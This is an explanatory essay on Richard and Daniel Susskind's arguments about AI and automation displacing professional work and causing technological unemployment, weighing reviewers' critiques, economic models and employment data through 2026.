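# Richard and Daniel Susskind on the automation of the professions and a world without work

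## Why the Susskinds expect the traditional professions to be dismantled

Richard and Daniel Susskind are a British father and son who write about how technology affects work. Richard trained in law and has written about computers and legal services since the 1980s. He has advised the Lord Chief Justice, the head of the judiciary of England and Wales, on information technology. Daniel is an economist and a former policy adviser in the British government. Their 2015 book, *The Future of the Professions*, argues that machines and new kinds of worker will gradually take over much of what doctors, lawyers, teachers, accountants and other experts do. Daniel's *A World Without Work* (2020) extends the argument to the whole economy and considers what happens if there isn't enough paid work for everyone.

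Richard came to the subject by building a legal AI system. He wrote a doctorate on AI and law at Oxford in the 1980s, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Book talk*, and in 1988 he and the Oxford law professor Phillip Capper released the Latent Damage System. Parliament had passed the Latent Damage Act two years earlier to settle how long people have to sue over damage that surfaces late, and Capper was the leading authority on it. The program turned his knowledge into a decision tree with more than two million paths. Users answered questions and learned, without having to ask Capper, whether the Act applied and when the time to sue ran out. Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, a paper for the American Philosophical Society that condenses the book of the same name, describe the program as the first commercially available AI system in law.

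### The grand bargain

The book's argument starts from the fact that no one can know everything. People cannot work out alone how to deal with every illness, dispute, tax bill and decision about their children's education, so they turn to professionals. Professionals have what the Susskinds call practical expertise, meaning the knowledge, experience, skill and know-how that such problems require. To organise access to this expertise, society has made what the Susskinds call the grand bargain. Society gives each profession exclusive rights to do certain work, and in return trusts it to look after the expertise behind that work. Under this bargain, according to Lippe's *Will there be a ‘New Deal’ for the legal profession?*, professionals define their own service and credentials and enjoy reasonably high prestige and income. In exchange, they keep their expertise up to date, act honestly and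 put clients' interests ahead of their own.

The Susskinds tie this bargain to the technology of print. On their account, societies have stored and shared knowledge through speech, then handwriting, then print, and are now moving to digital technology. The modern professions grew up with print, when expertise was kept in books that only trained people could navigate. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship reviews, considered this link the book's main advance on Richard's earlier work. On this view, the professions are one solution to the problem of storing knowledge rather than a permanent feature of civilised life, and a society that stores knowledge differently may not need the same solution.

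The Susskinds also say that the old solution does not work well. Most people and institutions cannot afford first-rate professionals, or any at all. Professionals rely on old-fashioned methods when better ones exist. Outsiders cannot follow what they do, sometimes because the work is hard and sometimes, the Susskinds suspect, because obscurity suits the professionals. Because the best practitioners are few, only a lucky minority gets the best advice. Lippe adds that the public widely sees lawyers as serving their own incomes, which would breach the bargain's central term.

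These charges are easier to accept than the conclusion the Susskinds draw from them. Tony Bates, a specialist in online learning who admired much of the book, objected to the inference that society must reinvent the present system because it cannot afford it. Legal aid and public hospitals are also answers to high prices. The Susskinds need to show that technology now offers a better answer than more professionals would, and they spend most of the book trying to do so.

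### Tasks and the AI fallacy

A job is a bundle of tasks, and technology changes it piece by piece. Some tasks still need a traditional professional, some can go to a less qualified person, and some need no person at all. The Susskinds call the gradual, continuing spread of machines into tasks that only people could do before "task encroachment". They contrast this with the picture that *The Economist* ran with its review of the book, which showed a robot called "Professor Dr Robot QC" with a lawyer's wig, a doctor's stethoscope and an accountant's ledger. They do not expect a robot like this to replace a professional overnight. Lawyers who think in terms of whole jobs feel safe because no machine can do everything they do, but once a firm breaks their work into parts, many of the parts turn out to be fairly routine.

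To consider how far automation can spread, the Susskinds draw on a mistake that Richard and other researchers in AI and law made in the 1980s, when they believed that no computer would beat a world champion at chess. The only way they knew to build an expert system was to ask an expert to explain how they solved a problem, then write the explanation out as rules. That worked with Capper, but a chess champion relies on intuition and experience and cannot explain how he plays beyond a few tips. The researchers reasoned that if the expert could not state the rules, nobody could write the program.

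In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. It could examine up to 330 million moves a second, while a great player manages perhaps 100 in a turn, so it no longer mattered that Kasparov couldn't explain how he chose his moves. The Susskinds draw from this the idea of the "AI fallacy", the mistaken belief that a machine can match an expert only by copying how the expert thinks.

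Their medical example is a system from Stanford University that judges from a photograph whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The researchers ran a pattern-recognition algorithm over 129,450 images of past cases, more than any doctor sees in a lifetime, rather than asking dermatologists to explain their reasoning. The algorithm classified new lesions as accurately as leading dermatologists. Daniel later called the underlying change in AI the Pragmatist Revolution, in which researchers stopped trying to imitate human thought and began to judge a machine by how well it did the task.

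The Susskinds use the same reasoning to answer professionals who say that a machine cannot exercise judgement. They argue that people ask for a professional's judgement because they face uncertainty, so the better question is whether a machine can handle uncertainty better than a person, and with enough data it often can. This is persuasive for skin lesions, since a laboratory test can settle who was right. It is less persuasive where no later test exists. A client who must choose between settling a family quarrel and fighting it in court is partly unsure what she wants, and data from more cases does not remove that kind of doubt.

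### Other ways to share expertise

If experts need not be the only channel for expertise, what else might be? The book sets out seven models. In the traditional one, a client consults a human professional who works in a firm, hospital or school and gives advice one to one. The other six loosen that arrangement in different places:

- Networked experts are still professionals, but they work through online platforms, job by job. Doctor on Demand does this in medicine and Axiom in law.
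- Para-professionals are less expert people with good tools. A nurse practitioner with the Stanford system could offer diagnostic support that once called for someone more senior.
- Knowledge engineering puts specialists' knowledge into a system for lay people to use, as the Latent Damage System did. Tax software is the mass-market version; the 2018 paper reports that almost 48 million Americans used online systems to file their returns.
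- Communities of experience let people who have had a problem help others who have it now. More than 600,000 patients compared symptoms and treatments on the website PatientsLikeMe.
- Embedded knowledge builds the rule into the equipment. A player with real cards can cheat at Solitaire by putting a red five on a red six, but on a phone the card goes back where it came from.
- Machine-generated expertise comes from systems that produce and share it with no human involvement. A chatbot answering a tenant's legal question is the obvious example today, though the book came out seven years before ChatGPT.

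The Susskinds insist that the last of these, which popular debate focuses on, is only one of six. The others matter to their case because they can work with much less advanced technology. A profession could lose a good deal of its work to nurses, websites and form-filling software even if no machine matched its best members.

### What exactly they predict

For now and in the medium term, the Susskinds expect two futures to run side by side. In one, professionals use technology to do their traditional work more efficiently. In the other, machines and people quite unlike traditional professionals take over more and more of the tasks. The Susskinds expect the second future to dominate in the long run. They write in the book that "we will neither need nor want professionals" to work as they did in the twentieth century.

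In the medium term, the Susskinds expect professionals to move to new roles as some tasks disappear, rather than face mass unemployment. They list thirteen such roles, including data scientist, knowledge engineer and process analyst. Many require skills that professional schools do not teach, and the Susskinds wonder whether people used to old ways of working will adapt. They also argue that none of this is inevitable. Societies can decide that machines should not do certain things, such as pass life sentences, and can decide who owns the new stores of expertise, which large technology companies might otherwise control.

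The Susskinds give no date for "the long run". The Jotwell reviewer called them elusive on this point, and the lack of a date makes their forecast hard to refute.

### What reviewers thought was missing

The most serious doubts concern what professionals provide besides answers. Clients trust a solicitor partly because the solicitor owes them duties, can be sued and can lose the right to practise. Jennifer Miller, reviewing the book for the LSE Review of Books, was surprised that a writer with Richard's legal background set aside liability and accountability. Bates worried about the argument that trust matters less than reliability.

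The Susskinds answer that clients value professionals for results. As Richard later put it, people do not want doctors, they want health. He adds that for many people the real alternative to a machine is no help at all, and that human judges are hardly transparent either, since their published reasons may not be the ones that moved them. The point about having no help is strong and applies to a great many people. The other arguments do not settle who is accountable when a case goes wrong, because reliability is measured over many cases and a low error rate does not establish whom an injured person can sue.

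Bates also argued that education has to develop critical thinking, evaluation and creativity, which big data and AI are unlikely to supply. He thought the book said too little about tacit knowledge, the things experts can do but cannot put into words. The AI fallacy is a fair reply to the point about tacit knowledge, since Kasparov's skill was also tacit and a computer still beat him. On teaching, the Susskinds say that technology ends the monopoly of the lecturer at the front of the room, but leaves more work for a guide at the student's side and creates new jobs such as designing educational software. This concedes more to Bates than it refutes, because a guide who draws out a student's reasoning is still a teacher.

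Miller pressed hardest on security. The book explicitly leaves out privacy, confidentiality and what the Susskinds call the dark side of the internet. A country that moves its diagnostic expertise from thousands of doctors into one system gives attackers a single target, and an outage or a covert change would reach every patient at once. The 2017 paperback added a thirteenth role for future professionals, the "digital security guard". This is a sensible addition, but guarding the system doesn't address Miller's point that the expertise now sits in one place.

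She also observed that the professions have been a path to stable, well-paid and interesting work. The Susskinds can point to their list of new roles, which includes craftspeople and specialist "empathizers". Nobody can yet say whether those jobs would be as numerous or as good.

### The record since 2015

The Jotwell reviewer thought Richard was on the right track but was "still waiting for conclusive examples" of technology displacing lawyers. Ten years of American employment data do not provide them. The official count of lawyers rose about 24 percent, from 609,930 in May 2015 (Diamond, *Another banner year for lawyers, BLS reports*) to 754,500 in May 2025 (U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). The bureau's survey of employers leaves out self-employed lawyers and partners in unincorporated firms.

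*Employed full time*, a series in the Federal Reserve's public database, FRED, uses a separate survey of households and shows a smaller increase in full-time salaried lawyers, from 803,000 in 2015 to 872,000 in 2025. The 2015 figure was unusually high, and the increase from 2016 is 17 percent.

| Measure (United States) | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, survey of employers | 609,930 (2015) | 754,500 (2025) |
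| Lawyers in full-time salaried work, survey of households | 803,000 (2015) | 872,000 (2025) |
| Employment at accounting firms, 2017 = 100 | 100 (2017) | 113.4 (2024) |

Employment at firms of certified public accountants, including their non-accountant staff, rose 13 percent between 2017 and 2024, despite a slight fall in 2024, according to FRED's *Employment for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services*. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* projects 5 percent growth in the occupation between 2024 and 2034. For bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, who do more of the routine work, the bureau projects a 6 percent fall from 2025 to 2035. This split fits the Susskinds' analysis by task, but these are projections, and the decline has not yet happened.

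Something similar may be happening to beginners in law. Mehta (2026) reports in *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone* that American legal services employed about 1.245 million people in July 2026, 21,700 more than a year before, while jobs for the class of 2025 fell at firms with more than 500 lawyers. One weak year at the largest firms could have several causes. Junior hiring there is still important to watch, because junior lawyers do much of the work that divides most easily into tasks.

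The medium-run forecast has held so far, in that there has been no mass unemployment in these professions. This is weak support for the book, because someone who thought all of it mistaken would also have predicted more lawyers. The long-run forecast remains untested.

Some of the Susskinds' examples and technical predictions have held up better than others. Their standard example of a machine that could answer questions on anything was IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Such machines are now everywhere, but they were not developed from Watson, and IBM sold its Watson health data business in 2022. Edmodo, a social network for schools that the book cited as a sign of change, closed the same year. For law, the 2018 paper cites a J. P. Morgan program that reads loan agreements in seconds, replacing a claimed 360,000 hours of lawyers' time. The paper relies on a news report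 whose headline attributes those hours to lawyers and loan officers together.

The Susskinds also predicted in the paper that the average desktop computer would match the processing power of a human brain by 2020. There is no agreed way to measure a brain's processing power, and the question matters much less now that the systems that draft contracts run in data centres. An estimate of 40 to 50 billion connected devices by 2020 proved far too high. Commercial driverless vehicles, which they expected within a few years, now carry paying passengers in several American cities. The Susskinds were right, against most of their critics, in their broad claim that machines would soon draft, diagnose and advise at a level most professionals thought impossible.

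### Richard Susskind since ChatGPT

Generative AI surprised Richard as well. In a June 2025 interview, the American Arbitration Association's *Systems vs. Mindsets*, he said that nobody in his field in the 1980s or 1990s had imagined anything so powerful, and that it arrived far sooner than he had expected. His book *How to Think About AI* (2025) divides people into process-thinkers, who care how a system works, and outcome-thinkers, who care what it achieves. Cross, in *How to Think About AI*, suspects that most lawyers are process-thinkers, because knowing a little about how AI works ("just text prediction") helps them conclude that it cannot threaten them. Richard calls that conclusion "not-us thinking". He and Daniel first encountered it while researching their 2015 book, when members of each profession saw far more scope for AI in other professions than in their own.

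The 2025 book also shifts the argument by distinguishing automation, which computerises an existing task, from innovation, which uses technology to do what was not possible before, and elimination, which removes the problem altogether. Botsford, in *Book review*, retells its example of elimination. In the 1890s horse manure was overwhelming the world's cities, and the car ended the crisis without any need for a machine to clear the streets. The legal equivalent would be a system that stops disputes from arising. In the interview Richard called it "weird" that leading economists still analyse AI as the substitution of machines for people, task by task. This sits awkwardly with a book he co-wrote, which taught its readers to think in tasks. The two positions are consistent if analysis by task describes how professional work erodes at first and elimination describes how some of it ends, but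 elimination is much harder to forecast and cannot be detected by counting automatable tasks.

He is more cautious about timing than many newcomers. He told the interviewers that people overstate what will happen in the next two or three years because they confuse a technology's advance with its adoption, and he expects the large changes in the 2030s. In the meantime, he says, elite firms privately see AI as a way to raise profits within their existing structure.

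In 2026 Richard marked the thirtieth anniversary of his book *The Future of Law* with an edition that comments on how each chapter has aged. *Rezension "The Future of Law"* (2026), a review on the German legal news site beck-aktuell, found the comments self-critical and judged that the core theses had held up, though not every forecast had. In the new introduction, Richard asks lawyers to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems that match human performance across all cognitive tasks. The 2015 book put no date on its long-run forecast for the professions, and the new edition comes closer to giving one. Rose (2026), in *Susskind*, quotes him as expecting generative AI to be reliable "for most practical purposes" by the early 2030s. He expects that most systems would then need no human supervision, and that a human in the loop would be more likely to lower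 performance than to raise it. He allows that criminal law might be an exception, because society may regard human involvement there as important in itself.

Senior figures in English law now accept much of this. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has predicted that AI agents could become the "default doorway" into the justice system and spot legal problems before people recognise them (Hilborne, 2026, *Agentic AI could become “default doorway” into justice system*). Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, thinks AI may leave a smaller "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges. But he wants them to supervise the machines, and would train them without AI so that they can do so (Hilborne, 2026, *Sales*).

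He and Richard could therefore both be right that fewer lawyers will remain and still disagree about whether those lawyers improve the result. Evidence could settle that disagreement, but little is coming from the courts so far. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, describes a review that found the justice system measures AI by operational efficiency and not by whether it helps people deal with their legal problems.

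## How paid work could run short

After *The Future of the Professions*, which was about experts, Daniel Susskind turns to workers in general in *A World Without Work*. He asks whether there will be enough paid work to go round if machines keep taking over tasks, and answers in the introduction that at some point this century there will not be. To defend that answer, he has to deal with the fact that people have predicted mass unemployment from machines for more than two hundred years and have been wrong every time.

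### Why past fears were wrong

During the Industrial Revolution, British workers known as Luddites smashed machines because they feared losing their work. Susskind's *Automation Anxiety* (2025), the opening lecture of a series at Gresham College in London, includes a chart of British unemployment from 1760 to 1900. The rate rises and falls, but new machines never caused lasting mass unemployment. They did hurt workers' pay, although productivity rose, and they turned skilled crafts such as hand weaving into low-skilled work. Susskind thinks the Luddites had real grievances and were mistaken only about the number of jobs.

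He explains their mistake with two forces. The substituting force displaces people from tasks and lowers demand for their work. The complementing force raises demand for people's work at tasks that machines have not yet taken over. The substituting force is easy to see when a weaver loses his job to a loom, but the complementing force is harder to see because it works through cheaper cloth, richer customers and trades that nobody has thought of yet. Worried people therefore missed most of the gains when they noticed the losses. Susskind (2025), in *The Economics of Work and Technology*, calls the period in which the complementing force has outweighed the substituting force the "Age of Labour".

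On this account, the force that won over the past two centuries need not keep winning. The economist Wassily Leontief made a similar point in the early 1980s, when he feared that computers would do to people what cars and tractors had done to horses. Horses had been essential to economic life for millennia, but that record was no guide to what happened to them after the combustion engine arrived.

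Still, the complementing force has persisted through steam, electricity and the computer, which is good evidence that it is robust, so anyone who expects it to fail needs to explain how. In *Technological Unemployment*, Susskind (2021) complains that economists had treated task encroachment almost entirely as strengthening the substituting force. He argues that it also weakens the complementing force, and he divides that force into three effects to show how.

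### Better tools, and the chess example

The productivity effect is the most direct of the three. A satnav helps a taxi driver in unfamiliar streets, and a spreadsheet lets an accountant do harder tax calculations. If customers get lower prices or better service, they buy more, and demand for drivers and accountants goes up. This helps workers only while a person remains the best choice for the rest of the job. Once cars drive themselves, making human drivers better with a satnav no longer raises demand for them. Candle makers lost this benefit long ago, when machines took over their work.

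Susskind's main example is chess. After Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, he took comfort in "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. In 2005 the website playchess.com held a tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, and the mixed teams beat even the strongest computers. Kasparov concluded that such partnerships worked best across the whole economy. Then in 2017 Google's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. After a day of training it played a hundred games against the best existing chess program and did not lose one. In *A World Without Work*, a Gresham lecture that shares the book's title, Susskind (2026) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's verdict that the human now adds "absolutely nothing" to the team.

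The 2017 match set one machine against another, so it did not test a person working with AlphaZero. Cowen is very probably right anyway, given how far ahead the machine was. Generalizing from chess to the economy is harder, because chess is a single task with fixed rules and an undisputed winner, whereas in most jobs a person can stay useful long after a machine has taken over one part of the work. The example still refutes Kasparov's general formula. The best partnership in chess became pointless after twelve years, and partnerships elsewhere may not last any longer.

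### Growing and changing economies

Technology also helps workers indirectly by making the economy larger, which Susskind calls the bigger-pie effect. When productivity rises, incomes rise, people buy more, and somebody has to produce what they buy. The British economy grew 113-fold between 1700 and 2000. The economist Lawrence Summers has recalled that when he was a graduate student in the 1970s, "the stupid people" expected automation to destroy all the jobs, while the smart ones understood that more output meant more income and so more demand.

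Daniel Susskind argues that extra demand for goods may not create extra demand for workers, because machines may do the tasks that produce those goods. His doctoral thesis, *Technology and Employment* (2016), opens with John Stuart Mill's line that "demand for commodities is not demand for labour." He points out that British farms produce about five times as much as in 1860 with about a tenth of the workers, and British factories produce about 150 percent more than in 1948 with 40 percent of the workers. On these figures, output per worker has risen about fiftyfold in farming and sixfold in manufacturing.

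Workers who left older industries found other work because of the changing-pie effect: as people get richer they buy different things, and new industries need new kinds of worker. Daniel Susskind takes this argument seriously, noting that nobody in the 1780s could have predicted that one health service would eventually employ more people than there were men then working on Britain's farms. But new industries will hire people only if people are the best choice for the new tasks, and he sees signs that this is already less often the case. AT&T, the most valuable company in the United States in 1964, had 758,611 employees, while Apple, the most valuable in 2018, had 132,000. He also cites research finding that industries created in the first decade of this century accounted for only half a percent of American employment.

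The farm and factory figures show that an industry can increase its output for generations while employing fewer and fewer people, but they are not evidence that total employment falls. Britain has many more people in work now than in 1948, and Susskind himself points out that the decline of farm and factory jobs did not create vast pools of unemployed people. Some factory jobs were also lost because the work moved abroad, not because machines took it over.

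The comparison between AT&T and Apple is weaker. Apple's payroll excludes the workers at other companies who assemble its phones and the outside developers who write most of the apps, whereas AT&T made much of its own equipment. A company's stock market value is also a poor guide to how many people it employs. Walmart, for example, had more than two million employees in 2018. The half-percent figure is better evidence because it covers whole industries, but it leaves out new jobs in old industries, such as running an MRI scanner in a hospital.

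Daniel Susskind's argument holds across the whole economy only if the growing industries automate about as fast as they grow. The closest he comes to direct evidence is a study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of industrial robots in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. So the substituting force can be the stronger one overall, at least for one technology over a limited period.

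All three effects depend on what Susskind calls the "superiority assumption", the belief that people will be able to do whatever tasks the economy comes to need at a lower cost per unit than machines. In the book he expects that even at the end of the century some tasks will be too hard or too expensive to automate, and that people will want other people to do some of the rest. But he argues that no economic law guarantees enough demand for those remaining tasks to keep everyone in well-paid work. This is true, but there could still be enough demand, because people who have all the machine-made goods they want might spend most of their money on each other's time.

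### The routine-task theory

Much therefore depends on which tasks machines can do, and economists' earlier theory about this proved wrong. In the late twentieth century, most economists held that technology favoured skilled workers. In their standard model, a new technology could lower one group's pay relative to another's, but never in absolute terms. This made it hard even to describe mass unemployment caused by technology.

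In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane replaced this picture with one based on tasks. Under their theory, the ALM hypothesis, computers substitute for people in routine tasks and complement them in non-routine ones. A task is routine in their sense if people can state the rules they follow in doing it, because a programmer can then write those rules down for a machine. Driving through city traffic, reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque and diagnosing an illness all counted as non-routine, because people can't fully explain how they do them.

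The theory explained, as the older one could not, why middle-skilled jobs such as clerical work were shrinking as a share of employment in many countries while the shares of low-paid and high-paid jobs were growing. Clerical work is full of routine tasks, whereas cleaning and management are not. The theory was also reassuring, because it implied that there was a large amount of work machines could not do.

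Daniel Susskind's *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (2017) lists how quickly machines took on tasks that economists had considered hard to automate. An early type of driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 paper. In 2013 Autor and David Dorn classed taking orders and waiting at tables as hard to automate, and later that year two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 ordering tablets. In 2015 Autor gave identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse as another example of a hard task, and an app for it came out the same year.

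Autor's explanation was that machines now learn from examples the unspoken rules that people follow, which would mean the tasks were more routine than anyone had realised. Susskind thinks this is incomplete because a machine can also follow rules that no person uses, as he and his father argued in describing the AI fallacy. He proposes replacing "routineness" with "routinisability". A task is routinisable if some set of rules would let a machine do it, whether or not those rules resemble human thinking.

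He is right about the main point, but the original paper is more careful than the summary of its theory suggests. It says that machines could not do these tasks "at present", and a footnote adds that a computer need not reproduce everything a person does. The restaurant example also proves less than it seems, because a tablet takes the order but someone still has to bring the food.

Susskind's replacement for the ALM hypothesis has a drawback too, because it predicts less. The ALM hypothesis made predictions that could fail, and some did. Saying that machines will take over the routinisable tasks is close to saying that they will take over the tasks they can take over. Susskind writes in his thesis that in the limit everything is routinisable at a cost. This removes a false limit on what machines can do, but it doesn't predict which tasks they will take over next, or when.

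### The formal model

Susskind (2017), in *A Model of Technological Unemployment*, works out what would happen to pay if that limit disappeared. The model has workers and two kinds of machine. Traditional capital does tasks that people don't do, and so makes their work more valuable, as an oven does for a baker. Advanced capital, such as a robot baker, does the same tasks as people.

The economy produces a range of goods, and each good needs two tasks. Only traditional capital can do the second task. Either people or advanced capital can do the first:

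Output = (first task)^ψ × (second task)^(1−ψ)

First task = m × advanced capital + h × labour

Here m is the productivity of advanced capital, h is the productivity of a worker, and ψ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the spending on each good pays for the first task. The goods run from simple to complex, and people's advantage over machines is greatest for the complex ones. Firms use whichever is cheaper. There is therefore a cut-off, c, which is the fraction of goods that firms make with advanced capital, starting from the simplest. People make the rest. Because consumers divide their spending evenly among all the goods, workers' total pay is:

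Wage × number of workers = ψ × (1 − c) × total income

Better ovens don't change c, and wages keep pace with the returns to both kinds of capital. But improving the robot bakers raises c, which leaves workers producing a smaller set of complex goods and earning a smaller share of income.

Susskind then lets the model run over time. People save and invest in more advanced capital, whose productivity m grows at a steady rate, while workers' productivity h stays the same. At the cut-off, a worker and a machine must cost the same per unit of work done, which gives:

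Wage = (rental cost of advanced capital) × h ÷ m

The rental cost settles at a constant level and h does not change, but m grows for ever, so the wage falls towards zero. The cut-off rises until advanced capital makes everything. Workers' share of income falls to zero, leaving all of it to the owners of capital. Autor and Anna Salomons, who took a more optimistic view, described labour in this model as having "no place left to hide".

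The result depends on some strong assumptions. The plus sign in the equation for the first task makes people and advanced capital perfect substitutes, so no customer ever prefers a human baker. The wage falls to zero because machines improve without end while people do not improve at all. If h grew as fast as m, their ratio would stay constant and the wage would not collapse. The model also does not allow new tasks to appear, though a common reply to this kind of argument is that they will.

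The model also assumes that advanced capital can do the first task for every good, and that only how cheaply it does so varies. If people instead always did the first task for one good in twenty, workers would always receive at least a twentieth of the income from first tasks. Because total income keeps growing and the number of workers is fixed, their pay would eventually rise. According to the book, some tasks will stay with people, so the model's most alarming result does not follow from the book's own predictions.

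Susskind could answer that people might spend a smaller and smaller share of their income on the goods that workers still make. The model rules this out because it fixes the share of spending on each good, but in the thesis he lets these shares change. The outlook for workers improves if spending moves towards goods that people have an advantage in making, and becomes worse than in the basic model if it moves towards goods that machines make best. The outcome therefore depends as much on consumers' tastes as on the machines, and those tastes cannot be worked out from the mathematics.

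Susskind argues from the equations that the economy can settle down only once machines have driven labour out, but he had to run a simulation to trace how it gets there. The simulation uses one set of numbers, in which m grows by 5 percent a period. He says in a footnote that the simulation does not work for all possible values.

Although the paper's title refers to unemployment, everyone in its model keeps working as wages fall. In *Technological Unemployment*, Susskind treats lost jobs and falling pay as points on one scale, because if demand for people's work drops far enough, wages may become so low that some people would rather not work. He adds that this would be a serious problem even if only 15 or 20 percent of people lacked well-paid work.

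### Two kinds of technological unemployment

John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in 1930, for joblessness that arises when we find ways to save labour faster than we find new uses for it. Daniel Susskind divides it into two kinds. In frictional technological unemployment, there is enough work, but people lack the skills for it, live elsewhere or will not take it because of how they see themselves. In structural technological unemployment, there is too little demand for human work, and removing those obstacles would not help.

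Governments have mostly answered the familiar skills mismatch with more education. Susskind (2026) says in his February Gresham lecture, *Work, Out of Reach*, that these gaps are getting larger and harder to close. The place mismatch has also persisted, although writers announced the "death of distance" when the internet arrived. Silicon Valley's rise did little for someone laid off in the Rust Belt, the declining industrial region of the American Midwest and Northeast. During the pandemic, one American survey found that 71 percent of people earning over $180,000 could work remotely, compared with 41 percent of those earning under $24,000.

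Daniel Susskind considers the identity mismatch the least studied and perhaps the most important. Some American men who lost factory jobs would reportedly rather not work than take jobs they think of as women's, such as nursing, where women hold about 92 percent of the posts. In South Korea, half of the unemployed are college graduates, and Susskind suggests that some of them are holding out for work that fits their education.

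The evidence for this last mismatch is thin. South Korea sends most of its young people to college, so a large share of its unemployed would be graduates even if identity played no part. A former steelworker who turns down a job in a care home may also object to the pay. If so, a higher wage would solve the problem, and identity is the wrong explanation for it.

In the Gresham lectures, Susskind says frictional unemployment is the problem to worry about now and in the medium run. In September 2025 he saw few signs that AI was dramatically changing the number of jobs, though he thought it was already changing their nature, as machines had done in the Luddites' time. He adds that the distinction means little to the people affected, who are out of work either way.

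He raises structural unemployment only when he looks further ahead, in the April 2026 lecture. He presents it there as a scenario that is possible but "absolutely not" inevitable, in which demand for people's work would wither gradually as machines took over more tasks. This is more guarded than the book, which answered the question of whether there would be enough work with a plain "no".

Daniel Susskind's view of the technology has moved the other way. The book did not rely on machines that could outperform people at everything. Surveyed computer scientists had given such machines about an even chance of arriving within 45 years, and he doubted they would come that soon. In the lecture, he takes a structural shortage of work seriously partly because the heads of the leading AI companies expect to build AGI within a decade. He sets a higher bar for AGI than his father does, requiring machines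 to do all cognitive tasks more efficiently and effectively than people, not just match them. He warns that the companies profit from talking up their products, but he thinks their claim is credible for three reasons. He estimates that investment in AI this year will be about twice the cost of the whole Apollo programme, many talented people are entering the field, and the systems are improving so fast that researchers struggle to write new tests quickly enough. The money and talent are evidence of how hard the companies are trying, so his case rests mostly on the progress itself.

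Daniel Susskind puts no dates on the medium run, so it isn't clear when his warning about frictional problems should give way to his warning about a structural shortage of work. Job vacancies would offer a clue. If the problem is frictional, employers should have jobs they can't fill while people look for work. In a structural shortage, vacancies would become scarce too. But vacancies would be little help if pay fell first, as it does in his model, because people would still have jobs and unemployment could stay low for years.

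## Why many economists expect work to remain, and the evidence so far

Many economists accept that machines will keep taking over tasks but still expect plenty of work for people, because they think new tasks will appear. In 1990, for example, nobody managed a company's social media accounts. A forecast that counts only the tasks people do today leaves out such new work, so it can make work seem about to run out.

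### New tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose study of industrial robots supports Daniel Susskind's case, also developed the best-known argument against it. In their 2018 model, automation moves existing tasks from people to machines, which lowers workers' share of income and can lower their wages. At the same time, firms invent new and more complex tasks. People start with the advantage in these, so each new task raises demand for labour. Workers do well or badly depending on which process is faster.

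The model also has a mechanism that slows automation. When automation outpaces the creation of new tasks for people, labour becomes cheaper relative to machines, so firms gain less from automating another task and more from inventing one that uses people. Research then shifts towards inventing such tasks, which restores the balance. Under the right conditions, automation can continue forever while workers keep a steady share of income. If machines become cheap enough, however, the mechanism fails, and this model too ends with machines doing everything.

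This is a serious answer to Susskind's model of falling wages, which did not allow for new tasks. But Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have the advantage in new tasks, and the two sides disagree about whether people or machines will do them.

In the past, people usually did new tasks first, since engineers could hardly build a machine for work that nobody yet understood. General-purpose AI weakens this reason, because a model that already reads, writes and programs can attempt a new office task as soon as someone thinks of it. For example, checking the output of AI systems is a new task, and other AI systems already do some of it. The historical record therefore supports the economists less than it seems to, although it is still the only long record there is. Better data on new work would help, but Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* explains that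 jobs that emerge from new technologies are hard to capture in official statistics.

### Which tasks machines take

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automating part of a job depends on which tasks machines take over, not just how many. When machines take the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average. Fewer people are qualified to do it, so pay rises and employment falls. When machines take the expert tasks, more people can do what remains, so newcomers enter and pay falls.

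Their main example is two kinds of American clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost skilled work such as checking goods against specifications and computing prices, which left them with counting, stocking and weighing.

| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
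| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To test whether this pattern was general, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and matched them to pay and employment in 303 occupations. They scored each task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations whose work became more expert, while the reverse tended to happen where work became less expert. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations growing when they gained tasks and shrinking when they lost them.

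This is good evidence against predicting job losses by simply counting automatable tasks, and it also raises a difficulty for the Susskinds. Autor and Thompson assume that each job stays whole, with the same worker doing whatever the machine cannot, whereas the Susskinds expect firms to split professional work up and give the pieces to lower-paid people. If the Susskinds are right, the experts who remain may not see the higher pay.

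But the findings only compare how occupations fare, so they do not establish that there will be enough work overall. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in the number of accounting clerks, which is that computers made them so productive that employers needed fewer.

### The American labour market in late 2026

*White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the job openings rate rose to 4.6 percent in October 2026, the highest since May 2024. Openings increased by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI. Employers laid off or discharged only 1 percent of workers that month, close to a record low. If demand for people's work were collapsing, openings should be disappearing, so this is evidence against a structural shortage of work. It is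 not strong evidence, because an opening is only an intention to hire and the hiring rate did not change.

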